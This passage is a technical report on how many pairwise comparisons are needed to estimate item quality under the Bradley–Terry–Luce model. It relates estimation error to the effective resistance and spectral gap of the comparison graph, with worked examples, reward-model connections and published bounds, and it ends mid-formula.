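# How many pairwise comparisons are needed to estimate item quality, and how the choice of pairs sets the error

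## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and the comparison graph

Pairwise comparison measures quality by showing people two items at a time, asking which is better, and using a statistical procedure to turn the answers into a score for each item. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, chess ratings are based on it, and AI developers now use it to collect human preferences between model-written answers. People could instead grade each item on a five-star scale, but Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, point out that users differ in how they assign stars. Although a comparison yields at most one bit, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that its errors shrink at the same rate as those of numeric grades, up to constant factors. The choice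 between the two methods therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement of each kind is.

Suppose a chatbot has given 100 answers to one question, and there is enough money for 990 human judgements, each comparing two answers. There are 4,950 possible pairs. One plan is to put the answers in a line and compare each with its neighbour, ten times per pair, which spends the whole budget on 99 pairs. Another is to choose a reference answer and compare each of the other 99 with it ten times. A third is to compare 990 different pairs, a fifth of the total, once each. These plans cost the same but differ in accuracy. Working out the difference requires a model of the noisy judgements, a definition of error, and a way to describe the pattern of pairs.

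### The model

An item is anything whose quality someone wants to estimate, in this case an answer, and n is the number of items. Item i has a quality w_i, which is a positive number, and a score u_i = log w_i. The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model gives the probability that i beats j in one comparison:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

An answer of quality 3 beats an answer of quality 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Their scores differ by log 3, about 1.10.

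The odds that i beats j are w_i / w_j, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody compared A with C. Most of what can be said about which pairs to choose depends on this property. The property also nearly defines the model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retells a 1955 derivation by I. J. Good that starts from the multiplication of odds and arrives at the BTL formula.

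The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a similar model in 1927, using the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. Ernst Zermelo wrote down the BTL formula in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose among several options. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Thurstone's model and the BTL model usually give very similar fits.

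*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about human judges that is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula to hold. Every answer has a single true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. Theorems about estimation error usually also assume that all outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when one annotator judges hundreds of pairs and brings the same tastes to each.

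### What the comparisons can determine

Qualities of 30 and 10 give the same win probability as qualities of 3 and 1. Comparisons therefore determine the qualities only up to a common factor, and the scores only up to a common shift. A convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, removes the ambiguity.

A worse ambiguity arises if the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, because multiplying every quality in one group by 1,000 then leaves every observable probability unchanged. The comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an edge between every two items compared directly, must therefore be connected. Connecting 100 answers requires at least 99 pairs.

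Even a connected graph can fail to give an estimate. The standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed answers are most probable. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) maximizes

the sum over compared pairs of [wins of i over j] · log σ(u_i − u_j) + [wins of j over i] · log σ(u_j − u_i).

This is logistic regression, and a computer solves it quickly if a solution exists. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that the MLE is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two non-empty groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the loser to the winner of every comparison, the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. If group A has beaten group B but never lost to it, raising all of A's scores together always makes the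 data more probable, so the estimates diverge. The simplest case, which *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives as its example, is a player who has won at least once and never lost.

How often this happens depends heavily on the graph. In the line of 100 answers, each edge is the only route between its two ends, so each of the 99 pairs needs at least one win each way. If all the answers are equally good, ten judgements of a pair are unanimous with probability 1/512, and the chance that at least one pair is unanimous is about 18%. With five judgements per pair, it is over 99%. The plan with a reference answer has the same problem. If people instead judge 990 random pairs once each, every pair is necessarily unanimous, but the condition fails only about 0.6% of the time, because each answer is compared with about 20 others and rarely beats or loses to all of them.

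Researchers address this problem in various ways. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) credit half a win to an item that has lost every comparison with a neighbour. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) describe maximum likelihood with a penalty on large scores.

### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that earn high rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a trained language model, remove its final output layer, and attach a new one that produces a single number. The developers then adjust the network to maximize the average of

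log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the annotator preferred, y_l the other answer and r the reward. This is the BTL likelihood with r in the place of u_i. It also inherits the ambiguity: adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing, so only differences between rewards mean anything.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public dataset of human preferences, treats Bradley–Terry reward models as the conventional kind and also trains generative reward models, which critique an answer in writing before scoring it.

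Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the BTL model that share a likelihood but have very different data. On a public leaderboard of chatbots, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers. The comparison graph is then a set of disconnected edges. If every answer had its own free score, the data could not place an answer relative to any answer outside its pair. A reward model avoids this problem by computing all scores from the text with one shared set of parameters, so a judgement about one pair changes the scores of others. The classical results on comparison graphs therefore apply directly to ranking a fixed set of items, but extending them to reward models requires extra theory, especially because annotators mostly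 compare answers to the same prompt.

### Measures of error

Let k be the number of times people compare each connected pair, and let N be the total number of comparisons, which is k times the number of edges. The line of 100 answers has k = 10 and N = 990. The skewness b is an upper bound on the ratio of the best item's quality to the worst item's. With b = 10, the best answer beats the worst with probability at most 10/11.

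Suppose three answers have true qualities (3, 2, 1) and the estimate is (4, 2, 1). One measure of accuracy is the error in the score difference of a single pair. For the first and third answers, this error is log 4 − log 3, about 0.29, and the predicted win rate is 80% instead of the true 75%. For the second and third answers, the error is zero. A stricter measure is the largest such error over all pairs, which is also about 0.29 here. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses the stricter measure.

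The relative error compares the whole vectors, after the best possible rescaling:

relative error = min over α of ‖ŵ − αw‖ / ‖αw‖ = |sin of the angle between ŵ and w|,

where ŵ is the estimate. In the example it is 0.13. Negahban and colleagues instead rescale both vectors to sum to one before they compare them, which gives 0.14. In their 2019 paper Hendrickx and colleagues proved that this second version is never smaller than the sine and at most √2 · (1 + √b) times as large, provided that the estimates also stay within the skewness b.

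When errors are small, the relative error is also within a factor b of the root-mean-square score error (after the best common shift). This is because its square is a weighted average of the squared score errors, with weights proportional to w_i², and no weight is more than b² times another. A poor answer has a low weight, so its score can be badly wrong without adding much to the relative error.

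No power of b bounds the ratio of the largest error over all pairs to the relative error. If 100 answers are equally good and an estimate is right about 99 of them but puts the last one 65% too high, the largest pair error is 0.5 while the relative error is only 6.4%. The ratio between the two errors grows like √n as items are added. Conversely, if every estimated ratio of qualities is within a fraction ε of the truth, the relative error is at most ε, so a guarantee for the worst pair is stronger. Someone who must choose between two particular answers may care only about the error for that pair.

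### The graph as a matrix and as a circuit

The graph Laplacian L is a matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal, −1 for every two items that share an edge, and 0 elsewhere. For a triangle, where people compare all three pairs of three items, it is

```
 2  -1  -1
-1   2  -1
-1  -1   2
```

For any list of numbers x, one per item, the product xᵀLx equals the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all edges. If x is an error in the scores, this sum measures how strongly the error would show in the comparisons. The sum is zero when x is the same for every item, because comparisons depend only on differences between scores. The Laplacian spectral gap λ2, the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, is the smallest value of the sum when the entries of x average zero and their squares add up to one. The triangle has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, so λ2 = 3. In a graph with a bottleneck, λ2 is small because shifting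 a whole cluster of items relative to the rest changes the score differences only on the few edges between them.

The random-walk spectral gap is a different quantity, defined using a walk that moves at each step from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. It equals one minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix. On the triangle, the matrix has eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the gap is 3/2.

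The effective resistance R_ij is the voltage between items i and j when every edge is a one-ohm resistor and a current of one ampere enters at i and leaves at j. Any two corners of the triangle are connected by a direct route of one ohm in parallel with a detour of two ohms, so the resistance between them is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 of an ohm. Deleting one edge raises the resistance between its ends to 2 ohms. In matrix form, R_ij = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L† (e_i − e_j), where e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and L† is the pseudoinverse of L, used because L has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. R_avg and R_max are the mean and the largest resistance over all pairs of items, including pairs that nobody compares directly. Both equal 2/3 on the triangle.

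Papers use these symbols inconsistently, so a formula copied from one to another can easily be off by a factor of k or n.

| Quantity | Meaning throughout | Other conventions |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of items | Shah and colleagues write d for items and n for comparisons |
| w_i and u_i | quality and its logarithm | Shah and colleagues write w* for the scores |
| b | largest ratio of qualities | Han and colleagues use κ = log b |
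| L | one unit per edge | Shah and colleagues weight each edge by its share of all comparisons; Han and colleagues weight it by its number of comparisons, which makes their resistances k times smaller |
| R_avg | mean over pairs, 2·Tr(L†)/(n − 1) | the 2020 paper by Hendrickx and colleagues has Tr(L†)/n, about half as much when n is large |
| random-walk gap | one minus the second-largest eigenvalue | Negahban and colleagues use the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues after the first, which gives 1/2 on the triangle and 0 on a line |

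The Laplacian gap and the resistance are related, but only loosely. Han and colleagues give the general inequality

1/(n·λ2) ≤ R_max ≤ 2/λ2,

whose two ends differ by a factor of 2n, or 200 for the 100 answers. The triangle sits exactly at the upper end, and so does the plan with a single reference answer, where λ2 = 1 and R_max = 2. The line does not. Its largest resistance is 99 ohms, one for each edge between the two ends, while 2/λ2 is about 2,027. Judged by its spectral gap, the line looks some twenty times worse than its resistance would suggest, so it matters a good deal which of the two the estimation error follows.

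## A hand calculation: why the error between two items behaves like electrical resistance

When people have judged every connected pair many times, a short calculation shows whether the error follows the resistance or the spectral gap. It starts with a single pair and builds up to larger graphs.

### One pair

Suppose people compare items i and j k times and i wins a fraction F of the comparisons. As k grows, F approaches the BTL win probability p, and F/(1 − F) approaches w_i/w_j. The logarithm of the win ratio, log(F/(1 − F)), is therefore a natural estimate of the score difference u_i − u_j. The variance of F is p(1 − p)/k. The curve log(F/(1 − F)) has slope 1/(p(1 − p)) at p, so a small error in F becomes an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the logarithm. Variances scale with the square of that factor:

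var(log win ratio) ≈ [1/(p(1 − p))]² · p(1 − p)/k = v_ij/k,

where v_ij = 1/(p(1 − p)) = w_i/w_j + w_j/w_i + 2.

v_ij is 4 for equally good items, 5.3 if one item is three times as good as the other, and 12.1 if it is ten times as good. Lopsided pairs give less precise score differences because the worse item rarely wins, and the estimate depends on how often it does.

With k = 100 and equal items, the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Near an even match, the win probability changes by a quarter of the change in score, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in score corresponds to 5 percentage points in win probability. As expected, this matches the standard deviation of the fraction of heads in 100 fair coin tosses.

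### Two rules for combining pairs

Now suppose people compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The only estimate of u_A − u_C is the sum of the two log win ratios. Their errors are independent, so their variances add to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, just as resistances in series add.

If two separate routes lead from A to C, each gives its own estimate, with variances s and t. A weighted average with weight a on the first has variance a²s + (1 − a)²t, which is smallest at a = t/(s + t), where it equals

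st/(s + t) = 1/(1/s + 1/t).

The reciprocals of the variances, known as precisions, therefore add, just as the reciprocals of resistances add for resistors in parallel. In *Estimation on Graphs from Relative Measurements*, Barooah and Hespanha compare the formulas for two parallel measurements and two parallel resistors, which are identical when each resistance equals the variance of the corresponding measurement.

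The triangle needs both rules. Take three equally good items and 100 comparisons per pair. The direct estimate of u_A − u_B has variance 0.04, and the detour through C has variance 0.08. Together they give

1/(1/0.04 + 1/0.08) = 4 × (2/3)/100 ≈ 0.027,

a standard deviation of about 0.16 in score and about 4 percentage points in win probability. The 2/3 is the resistance of the triangle with one-ohm edges, and the 4 is v_ij. To get the same precision from direct comparisons alone, people would have to compare A with B 150 times. The 200 comparisons involving C are thus worth 50 direct ones for this pair, and they also pin down the score of C.

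Suppose A beats B 60 times out of 100, A beats C 55 times and C beats B 52 times. The direct estimate of u_A − u_B is log(60/40) = 0.41. The detour through C gives log(55/45) + log(52/48) = 0.28. The best combination puts two thirds of the weight on the direct estimate and one third on the detour, which gives 0.36, or a 59% chance that A beats B.

### The general formula

In most graphs, the routes between two items overlap. Routes that share an edge also share its error, so their precisions do not simply add. Karp, Elson and colleagues (2003) solved the same problem in *Optimal and Global Time Synchronization in Sensornets*, where they estimated the offset between two clocks in a sensor network from noisy comparisons. Their argument carries over to log win ratios.

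Any linear estimate of u_i − u_j multiplies each edge's log win ratio by some weight f and adds up the results. For the estimate to be right on average whatever the true scores are, the scores of all the other items must cancel. This happens exactly when the weights behave like a flow: one unit leaves i, one unit arrives at j, and whatever enters any other item also leaves it. The variance of the estimate is the sum of f²·v/k over all edges. A current f through a resistor of v ohms produces heat at the rate f²·v, and physics has a principle, due to Thomson, that current distributes itself so as to produce the least total heat. The best weights are therefore the currents that flow when one ampere enters at i and leaves at j. The heat that one ampere produces equals the effective resistance, so

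**var(û_i − û_j) ≈ R_ij/k, when each edge (i, j) has a resistance of v_ij ohms.**

In the triangle, 2/3 of an ampere flows through the direct edge and 1/3 through the detour. These fractions are the weights used above.

In matrix form, let L_v be the graph Laplacian with edge weights 1/v_ij instead of 1. The estimated scores then have covariance L_v†/k, and L_v† replaces L† in the formula for R_ij. Maximum likelihood reaches the same covariance when k is large, because the curvature of the log-likelihood at the true scores is k·L_v. The v_ij are not known in advance because they depend on the qualities. Hendrickx and colleagues (2020) estimate them from the observed win ratios, then fit the scores by least squares, giving less weight to the noisier edges.

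Unequal qualities change the numbers moderately. For the three answers of quality 3, 2 and 1, the edges have resistances of 4.2, 4.5 and 5.3 ohms, and the resistance between the best and the worst is 3.3 ohms. With k = 100, the standard deviation of their score difference is 0.18, slightly more than for equal items. The error in win probability is 3.4 percentage points, slightly less than for equal items, because the same change in score moves the win probability less when one side is already the favourite.

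More generally, every v_ij lies between 4 and b + 1/b + 2, where b is the skewness. Han and colleagues prove Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which states that raising any resistance in a circuit never lowers the resistance between two points. The variance therefore lies between 4/k and (b + 1/b + 2)/k times the one-ohm resistance. With b = 10, these multipliers are 4/k and 12.1/k, so someone who looks only at the graph and ignores the qualities misjudges the variance by a factor of about three at most.

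The same principle implies that adding an edge never raises the resistance between any two items. Comparisons with a third item may not reduce the error for a given pair, for instance if the third item is compared with only one other item, but they don't increase it when weighted correctly.

An indirect route can be more informative than a direct comparison. If one answer is 100 times as good as another, the edge between them has a resistance of 102 ohms, because the worse answer wins only about once in 101 comparisons. An intermediate answer, ten times as good as the worse one, provides a route with two edges of 12.1 ohms each, or 24.2 in total. Even if people split the same number of comparisons between those two edges, the indirect route has less than half the variance of the direct comparison.

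### Where the analogy came from

Surveyors used the electrical analogy first. They measure height differences between points, and the measurements around a closed loop never quite add up to zero. In *Survey‐net adjustment by electrical analogue*, Speert (1947) of the US Geological Survey described a panel of real resistors that did the least-squares correction. Each resistance was proportional to the length of a survey line, small voltages represented the mismatches, and the operator read the corrections off a voltmeter.

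Speert's circuit produced the estimates. According to Tjur's *Block Designs and Electrical Networks* (1987), the idea that resistance also gives their variance appears in a 1974 monograph on levelling by Borre and Meissl. Tjur proved the result for experiments that test several treatments in small groups, or blocks. One worked example is a triangle of three treatments in blocks of two, with the estimate split into a direct part and an indirect part in parallel. The resistance is 4/3 instead of 2/3 because each comparison is the difference of two noisy observations and counts as two resistors in series.

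Engineers studying sensor networks reached the same result. Barooah and Hespanha (2007), in *Estimation from Relative Measurements*, credit Karp and colleagues with the electrical analogy for clocks and extend it from single numbers to vectors, such as positions on a map. In medicine, *Network meta‐analysis and random walks* applies the series and parallel rules to trials that compare different pairs of treatments.

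Unlike in all these settings, the noise in a BTL measurement depends on the quantity being estimated, through v_ij. The log win ratio is also only approximately right on average. In 2019, Hendrickx and colleagues had to control both complications to turn the analogy into a theorem about pairwise comparisons.

### One hundred equal items

Suppose 100 answers are equally good and people compare each connected pair 100 times. Every edge then has a resistance of 4 ohms.

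In a chain, the two ends are 99 edges apart, so the resistance between them is 396 ohms, the variance is 3.96 and the standard deviation is about 2.0. An error of that size would make one of two equally good answers appear to have an 88% chance of beating the other. For neighbours in the chain, the standard deviation of the error is only 0.2.

In a star, people compare every answer with one reference answer, so any two of the other answers (the leaves) are two edges apart. The variance of the estimated difference between two leaves is 8/100, and the standard deviation is 0.28. The star does better than the chain with the same number of comparisons because errors accumulate over only two edges.

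In the complete graph, people compare all 4,950 pairs. The direct edge between two answers runs in parallel with 98 detours, one through each other answer. By symmetry, those 98 answers are all at the same voltage, so the edges among them carry no current. If a single edge has precision 1, the direct edge contributes 1 and each detour 1/2, for a total of 50. A single edge has a resistance of 4 ohms, so the resistance between the two answers is 4/50 = 0.08 ohms, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.28. Comparisons with other answers provide 98% of the total precision.

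| Graph | Pairs compared | Comparisons in all | Items | Standard deviation of the score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 99 | 9,900 | the two ends | 2.0 |
| Ring | 100 | 10,000 | two opposite items | 1.0 |
| Star | 99 | 9,900 | two leaves | 0.28 |
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 495,000 | any two | 0.028 |

The complete graph in the last row uses 50 times as many comparisons as the chain or the star, which accounts for much of its advantage over the star. The design calculations later in the report compare these graphs using the same total number of comparisons. The ring is a fairer comparison with the chain, because it adds only one edge, between the two ends, and so uses 1% more comparisons. That edge reduces the standard deviation for the former ends from 2.0 to 0.2, and for the worst pair in the graph from 2.0 to 1.0.

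The number of neighbours an item has is a poor substitute for the resistance. If we split the 100 answers into two groups of 50, compare all pairs within each group, and connect the groups by a single pair, every answer has at least 49 neighbours and the plan takes 245,100 comparisons. The standard deviation is 0.04 within a group but 0.21 for most pairs in different groups, because all the information about the difference between the groups comes from one edge. The star has a standard deviation of 0.28 with a twenty-fifth of the comparisons.

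Barooah and Hespanha (2009), in *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, make the same objection to using node degree, the number of neighbours, to measure how well a network supports estimation. They show that in very large networks, the variance grows in proportion to the distance between two nodes on a line, but only like the logarithm of the distance on a two-dimensional grid. On a three-dimensional grid, it stays below a fixed bound however far apart the nodes are. The nodes of a grid have few neighbours, but the number of routes between two distant nodes increases quickly with the dimension.

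Most of the useful routes are fairly short. In numerical tests on a two-dimensional grid, Barooah and Hespanha (2007) found that using only measurements within twice the distance between two nodes brought the variance to within 10% of the best possible value. Karp and colleagues also found that widening the band of clocks around the direct path gave rapidly diminishing returns.

### How large k must be

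The calculation replaces a curve with its tangent, which is accurate only if F is close to p on every edge. For two equal items and k = 100, the true variance of the log win ratio is about 2% above 4/k. For k = 10, the formula gives 0.40, but the true variance is 0.52 if we apply the half-win convention to unanimous pairs. Without that convention, the variance is undefined.

Lopsided pairs need many more comparisons. If one item is ten times as good as the other, the worse item loses all ten comparisons 39% of the time, and the estimate then reflects the convention more than the data. The estimate's reliability depends on the worse item's expected number of wins, which is about one with k = 10 and about nine with k = 100.

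With one comparison per pair, every log win ratio is infinite, so the edge-by-edge argument fails. Showing that maximum likelihood can still work well in this case requires other methods.

A large k also does not reduce errors that the judges share. Karp and colleagues call the independence of the errors crucial to their result. For example, if the annotators who compare two answers all overrate the longer one by the same amount, the estimated score difference converges to the wrong value as k grows, and the formula R_ij/k describes only the scatter around that value.

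## Proofs that bound the error by the spectral gap

The hand calculation is an approximation for large k and does not give the probability that the error stays below a given size. In the 2010s, two groups proved bounds on this probability for any connected comparison graph. Negahban and colleagues analysed their own method, Rank Centrality, and Shah and colleagues analysed maximum likelihood. Both groups' upper bounds on the error contain a spectral gap where the hand calculation has a resistance.

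### Rank Centrality

Rank Centrality estimates qualities with a random walk over the items. Let d_max be the largest number of neighbours any item has. At each step, a walker at item i picks each neighbour j with probability 1/d_max, then moves to j with probability equal to the fraction of their comparisons that j won. Otherwise the walker stays at i. The walker therefore tends to move from losers to winners, and the long-run share of time it spends at each item is the estimate of that item's quality.

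With unlimited data this estimate is exact. The walker would then move from i to j with probability w_j/(d_max·(w_i + w_j)). If the walker is at each item with probability proportional to its quality, the flow from i to j is proportional to w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j). The flow from j to i is the same, so the distribution does not change from one step to the next.

The triangle from the hand calculation serves as an example. A beat B 60 times out of 100, A beat C 55 times and C beat B 52 times. Every item has two neighbours, so a walker at A moves to B with probability 0.40/2 = 0.20. The full set of probabilities is:

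| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.575 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.440 | 0.260 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.240 | 0.485 |

If the walker starts at each item with probability 1/3, the probabilities after one step are 0.383, 0.293 and 0.323. After two steps they are 0.397, 0.283 and 0.319, and they settle at 0.403, 0.280 and 0.317. The estimated chance that A beats B is therefore 0.403/(0.403 + 0.280), or 59%, which matches the weighted average of the direct route and the detour.

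### How the gap enters the bound

Let P be the table of probabilities computed from the data, P* the table that unlimited data would give, and Δ = P − P* the noise. If π holds the true qualities, scaled to sum to one, then πP* = π, and the deviation of the walker's distribution from π obeys

next deviation = (current deviation)·P + π·Δ.

Each step shrinks the existing deviation by a factor ρ < 1, and the noise adds a new one. In the long run, the deviations add up to at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) times the deviation added in one step. When the noise is small, 1 − ρ is close to the spectral gap of the ideal walk P*, so the noise is amplified by at most about one over that gap. For equally good items, this bound is 4/3 on the triangle and about 2 when people compare all pairs of 100 items. On a line of 100 items it is about 4,000, because the walker needs thousands of steps to get from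 one end to the other.

Negahban and colleagues combine this argument with two further estimates. The size of Δ is at most a constant times √(log n/(k·d_max)) with high probability. The gap of the ideal walk is at least ξ·d_min/(b²·d_max), where d_min is the smallest number of neighbours and ξ is their version of the random-walk spectral gap. A change of norm costs another √b. The result is

**relative error ≤ C · b^(5/2) · (d_max/d_min) · (1/ξ) · √(log n/(k·d_max)),**

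with probability at least 1 − 4n^(−C/8), for a constant C of at least 8. The theorem requires k to be large enough that the right-hand side is at most 1/2. The error here is the version in which both quality vectors sum to one.

As stated, the bound is infinite when the comparison graph is a line or a star. On these graphs, a walk that moves at every step alternates between two sets of items, which makes ξ zero. The walk in Rank Centrality sometimes stays at the same item, so it does not alternate this way, and the ordinary random-walk spectral gap can replace ξ if the bound is loosened by a constant factor.

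The bound is nearly the best possible when people compare random pairs. If each item has d neighbours on average and d is at least a large multiple of log n, then ξ is at least 1/2 with high probability, and the error is at most of order √(log n/(kd)) for fixed b. Negahban and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of 1/√(kd). The upper bound implies that slightly more than n log n comparisons are enough to make the error small, and a random graph needs about that many edges to be connected.

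The constants are far too pessimistic for planning a study. For 400 items with b = 10, the theorem for random graphs requires about 4.9 billion comparisons per item. In simulations with about 1,900 per item, Rank Centrality's error was almost indistinguishable from that of maximum likelihood and from the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum error for unbiased estimators. The theorem shows how the error scales, but even the scaling is reliable only on some graphs. On a line, the spectral-gap bound grows like n², whereas the resistance bound of Hendrickx and colleagues grows like √n.

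On a star, the bound grows like √n because of the ratio d_max/d_min, which is 99 for 100 items. In the hand calculation, however, the error between two leaves does not depend on the number of leaves. *Accelerated Spectral Ranking* (Agarwal, Patil and Agarwal, 2018) traced the problem to the time the walker spends waiting at leaves. A walker at a leaf picks the centre with probability 1/99, so when the items are equally good it waits 198 steps on average before moving.

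Their walk instead divides by each item's own number of neighbours, which cuts the wait to two steps. Its long-run distribution is proportional to quality times number of neighbours, so dividing it by the number of neighbours recovers the qualities. For three items of quality 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, where people compare the first with each of the other two but never compare those two with each other, the gap doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. For a star of n equal items, the gap grows by a factor of n − 1.

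Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the two walks give the same final estimates. Their better error bound therefore applies to Rank Centrality too, and the poor bound for the star was a weakness of the earlier proof. The new bound has b² instead of b^(5/2), and it replaces d_max with an average number of neighbours weighted by quality. It bounds a different error, half the sum of the absolute errors in the normalized qualities, and still has the spectral gap in the denominator. Replacing d_max matters for real data. In a set of comparisons between 21,207 YouTube videos, d_max was 600 times d_min.

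### Maximum likelihood

Shah and colleagues work with scores instead of qualities and cover a family of models that includes both Thurstone's and the BTL model. They assume that the true scores lie in a known range, and they prove that without such a limit the worst-case error is infinite. Their first theorem concerns the error in the Laplacian-weighted norm. When every connected pair has k comparisons, the square of this norm is the average, over the pairs that people compared, of

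[(û_i − û_j) − (u_i − u_j)]².

With maximum likelihood, the expected value of this average is at most of order n/N on every connected graph. Once N is large enough, no method can guarantee a smaller order. Unlike the hand calculation, the upper bound does not require many comparisons per pair.

The hand calculation suggests why the bound does not depend on the graph. For equal items, the variance for a compared pair is 4R_ij/k, and the resistances of the edges in any connected graph add up to n − 1, so the average variance over the edges is 4(n − 1)/N. With 495,000 comparisons of 100 equal items, the standard deviation for a compared pair is 0.028 whether people judge all pairs 100 times each or only the 99 pairs of neighbours on a line 5,000 times each. On the line, however, the norm leaves out almost all pairs, including the pair of end items, whose estimated difference has a standard deviation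 of 0.28.

Their second theorem covers the ordinary squared error, the sum of (û_i − u_i)² over all items. By the definition of λ2, this sum is at most 1/λ2 times the sum of squared errors over the edges, provided that both sets of scores sum to zero. Dividing the first theorem's bound by λ2 gives

**total squared score error ≤ constant · n/(k·λ2).**

The constant depends on the range of the scores, though Shah and colleagues treat it as fixed. For the BTL model, it grows like b⁴ when b is large and is about 84 times as large at b = 10 as at b = 1.

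They also prove that no graph can bring the worst-case total error below the order of n²/N. If people compare all pairs equally often, λ2 = n and the upper bound is also of order n²/N, so it matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. This is the case in which we can compare the pairwise method with ratings.

### Ratings or comparisons

Assume that each rating equals an item's true score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c, and that comparisons follow Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ in the score difference. If N ratings are spread evenly over n items, the mean squared error per item is σ_c²·n/N. For N comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues prove that the error per item lies between two constant multiples of σ²·n/N. (Their proposition gives this rate for the total error over all items, but the total is n times larger.) Both rates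 scale as n/N, so the choice between the methods depends only on the noise per answer. Shah and colleagues extend the analysis to annotators who pick the best of several items, and again only the constants change.

The constants in these bounds are too loose to show when comparisons and ratings are equally accurate, but that point can be calculated for nearly equal items and many answers. In that case, a comparison carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the difference with the same noise. Comparisons are then more accurate if their noise, σ, is below about 1.13·σ_c, where σ_c is the noise in a single rating. If people compared two items by silently rating both and subtracting, σ would be √2·σ_c, or 1.41·σ_c, and ratings would be more accurate.

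Shah and colleagues tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks of 10 to 25 items each, and randomly gave each worker a rating version or a comparison version. They turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items was rated higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
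|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are for a whole task, not for one question. Direct comparisons were less noisy in six of the seven tasks, but the gap was large only for circles and piano notes. Judging taglines is probably the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers, and comparisons had no advantage there. With either method, workers disagreed almost as often as coin tosses would.

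A second experiment measured the error of the final estimates. In each of 100 repetitions, Shah and colleagues drew five workers from each group and fitted the scores by maximum likelihood, without converting the ratings. For distances, the mean squared error per item was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with ratings. The corresponding errors were 0.44 and 0.51 for piano notes, and 0.36 and 0.35 for spelling. Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with ratings. One possible reason is that workers differ in how they use numerical scales, which the Gaussian model of ratings does not account for.

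### Graphs with a bottleneck

When the graph has a bottleneck, the factor 1/λ2 can make the upper bound much larger than the actual error. Take the earlier plan with two groups of 50 answers, all pairs compared within each group and a single pair between them. For equal items and large k, the hand calculation gives

total squared error ≈ (4/k) · (1/λ2 + 1/λ3 + … + 1/λn).

Each eigenvalue belongs to one pattern of errors across the items. The smallest, λ2, is about 0.038, and its pattern raises nearly all the scores in one group by the same amount and lowers those in the other. The other 98 eigenvalues are all at least 50. The reciprocal of λ2 is 26, while the other 98 reciprocals add up to only 2, so the λ2 pattern accounts for 93% of the squared error.

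The upper bound treats all 99 patterns as being as uncertain as this one, which replaces a sum of 28 with 99 × 26, or about 2,570. With k = 100, the typical error of a score is 0.11, but this step alone raises the calculated error to 1.0. The argument for Rank Centrality has the same weakness, because it multiplies all the noise by an amplification that applies only to the slowest pattern.

The lower bound of Shah and colleagues has a more complicated form. Let μ_i be the i-th smallest eigenvalue of L divided by the number of edges. For a large enough N, the worst-case total squared error of any method is at least of order

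(1/N) · max{ n², max over m of the sum of 1/μ_i from i = ⌈0.99m⌉ to m }.

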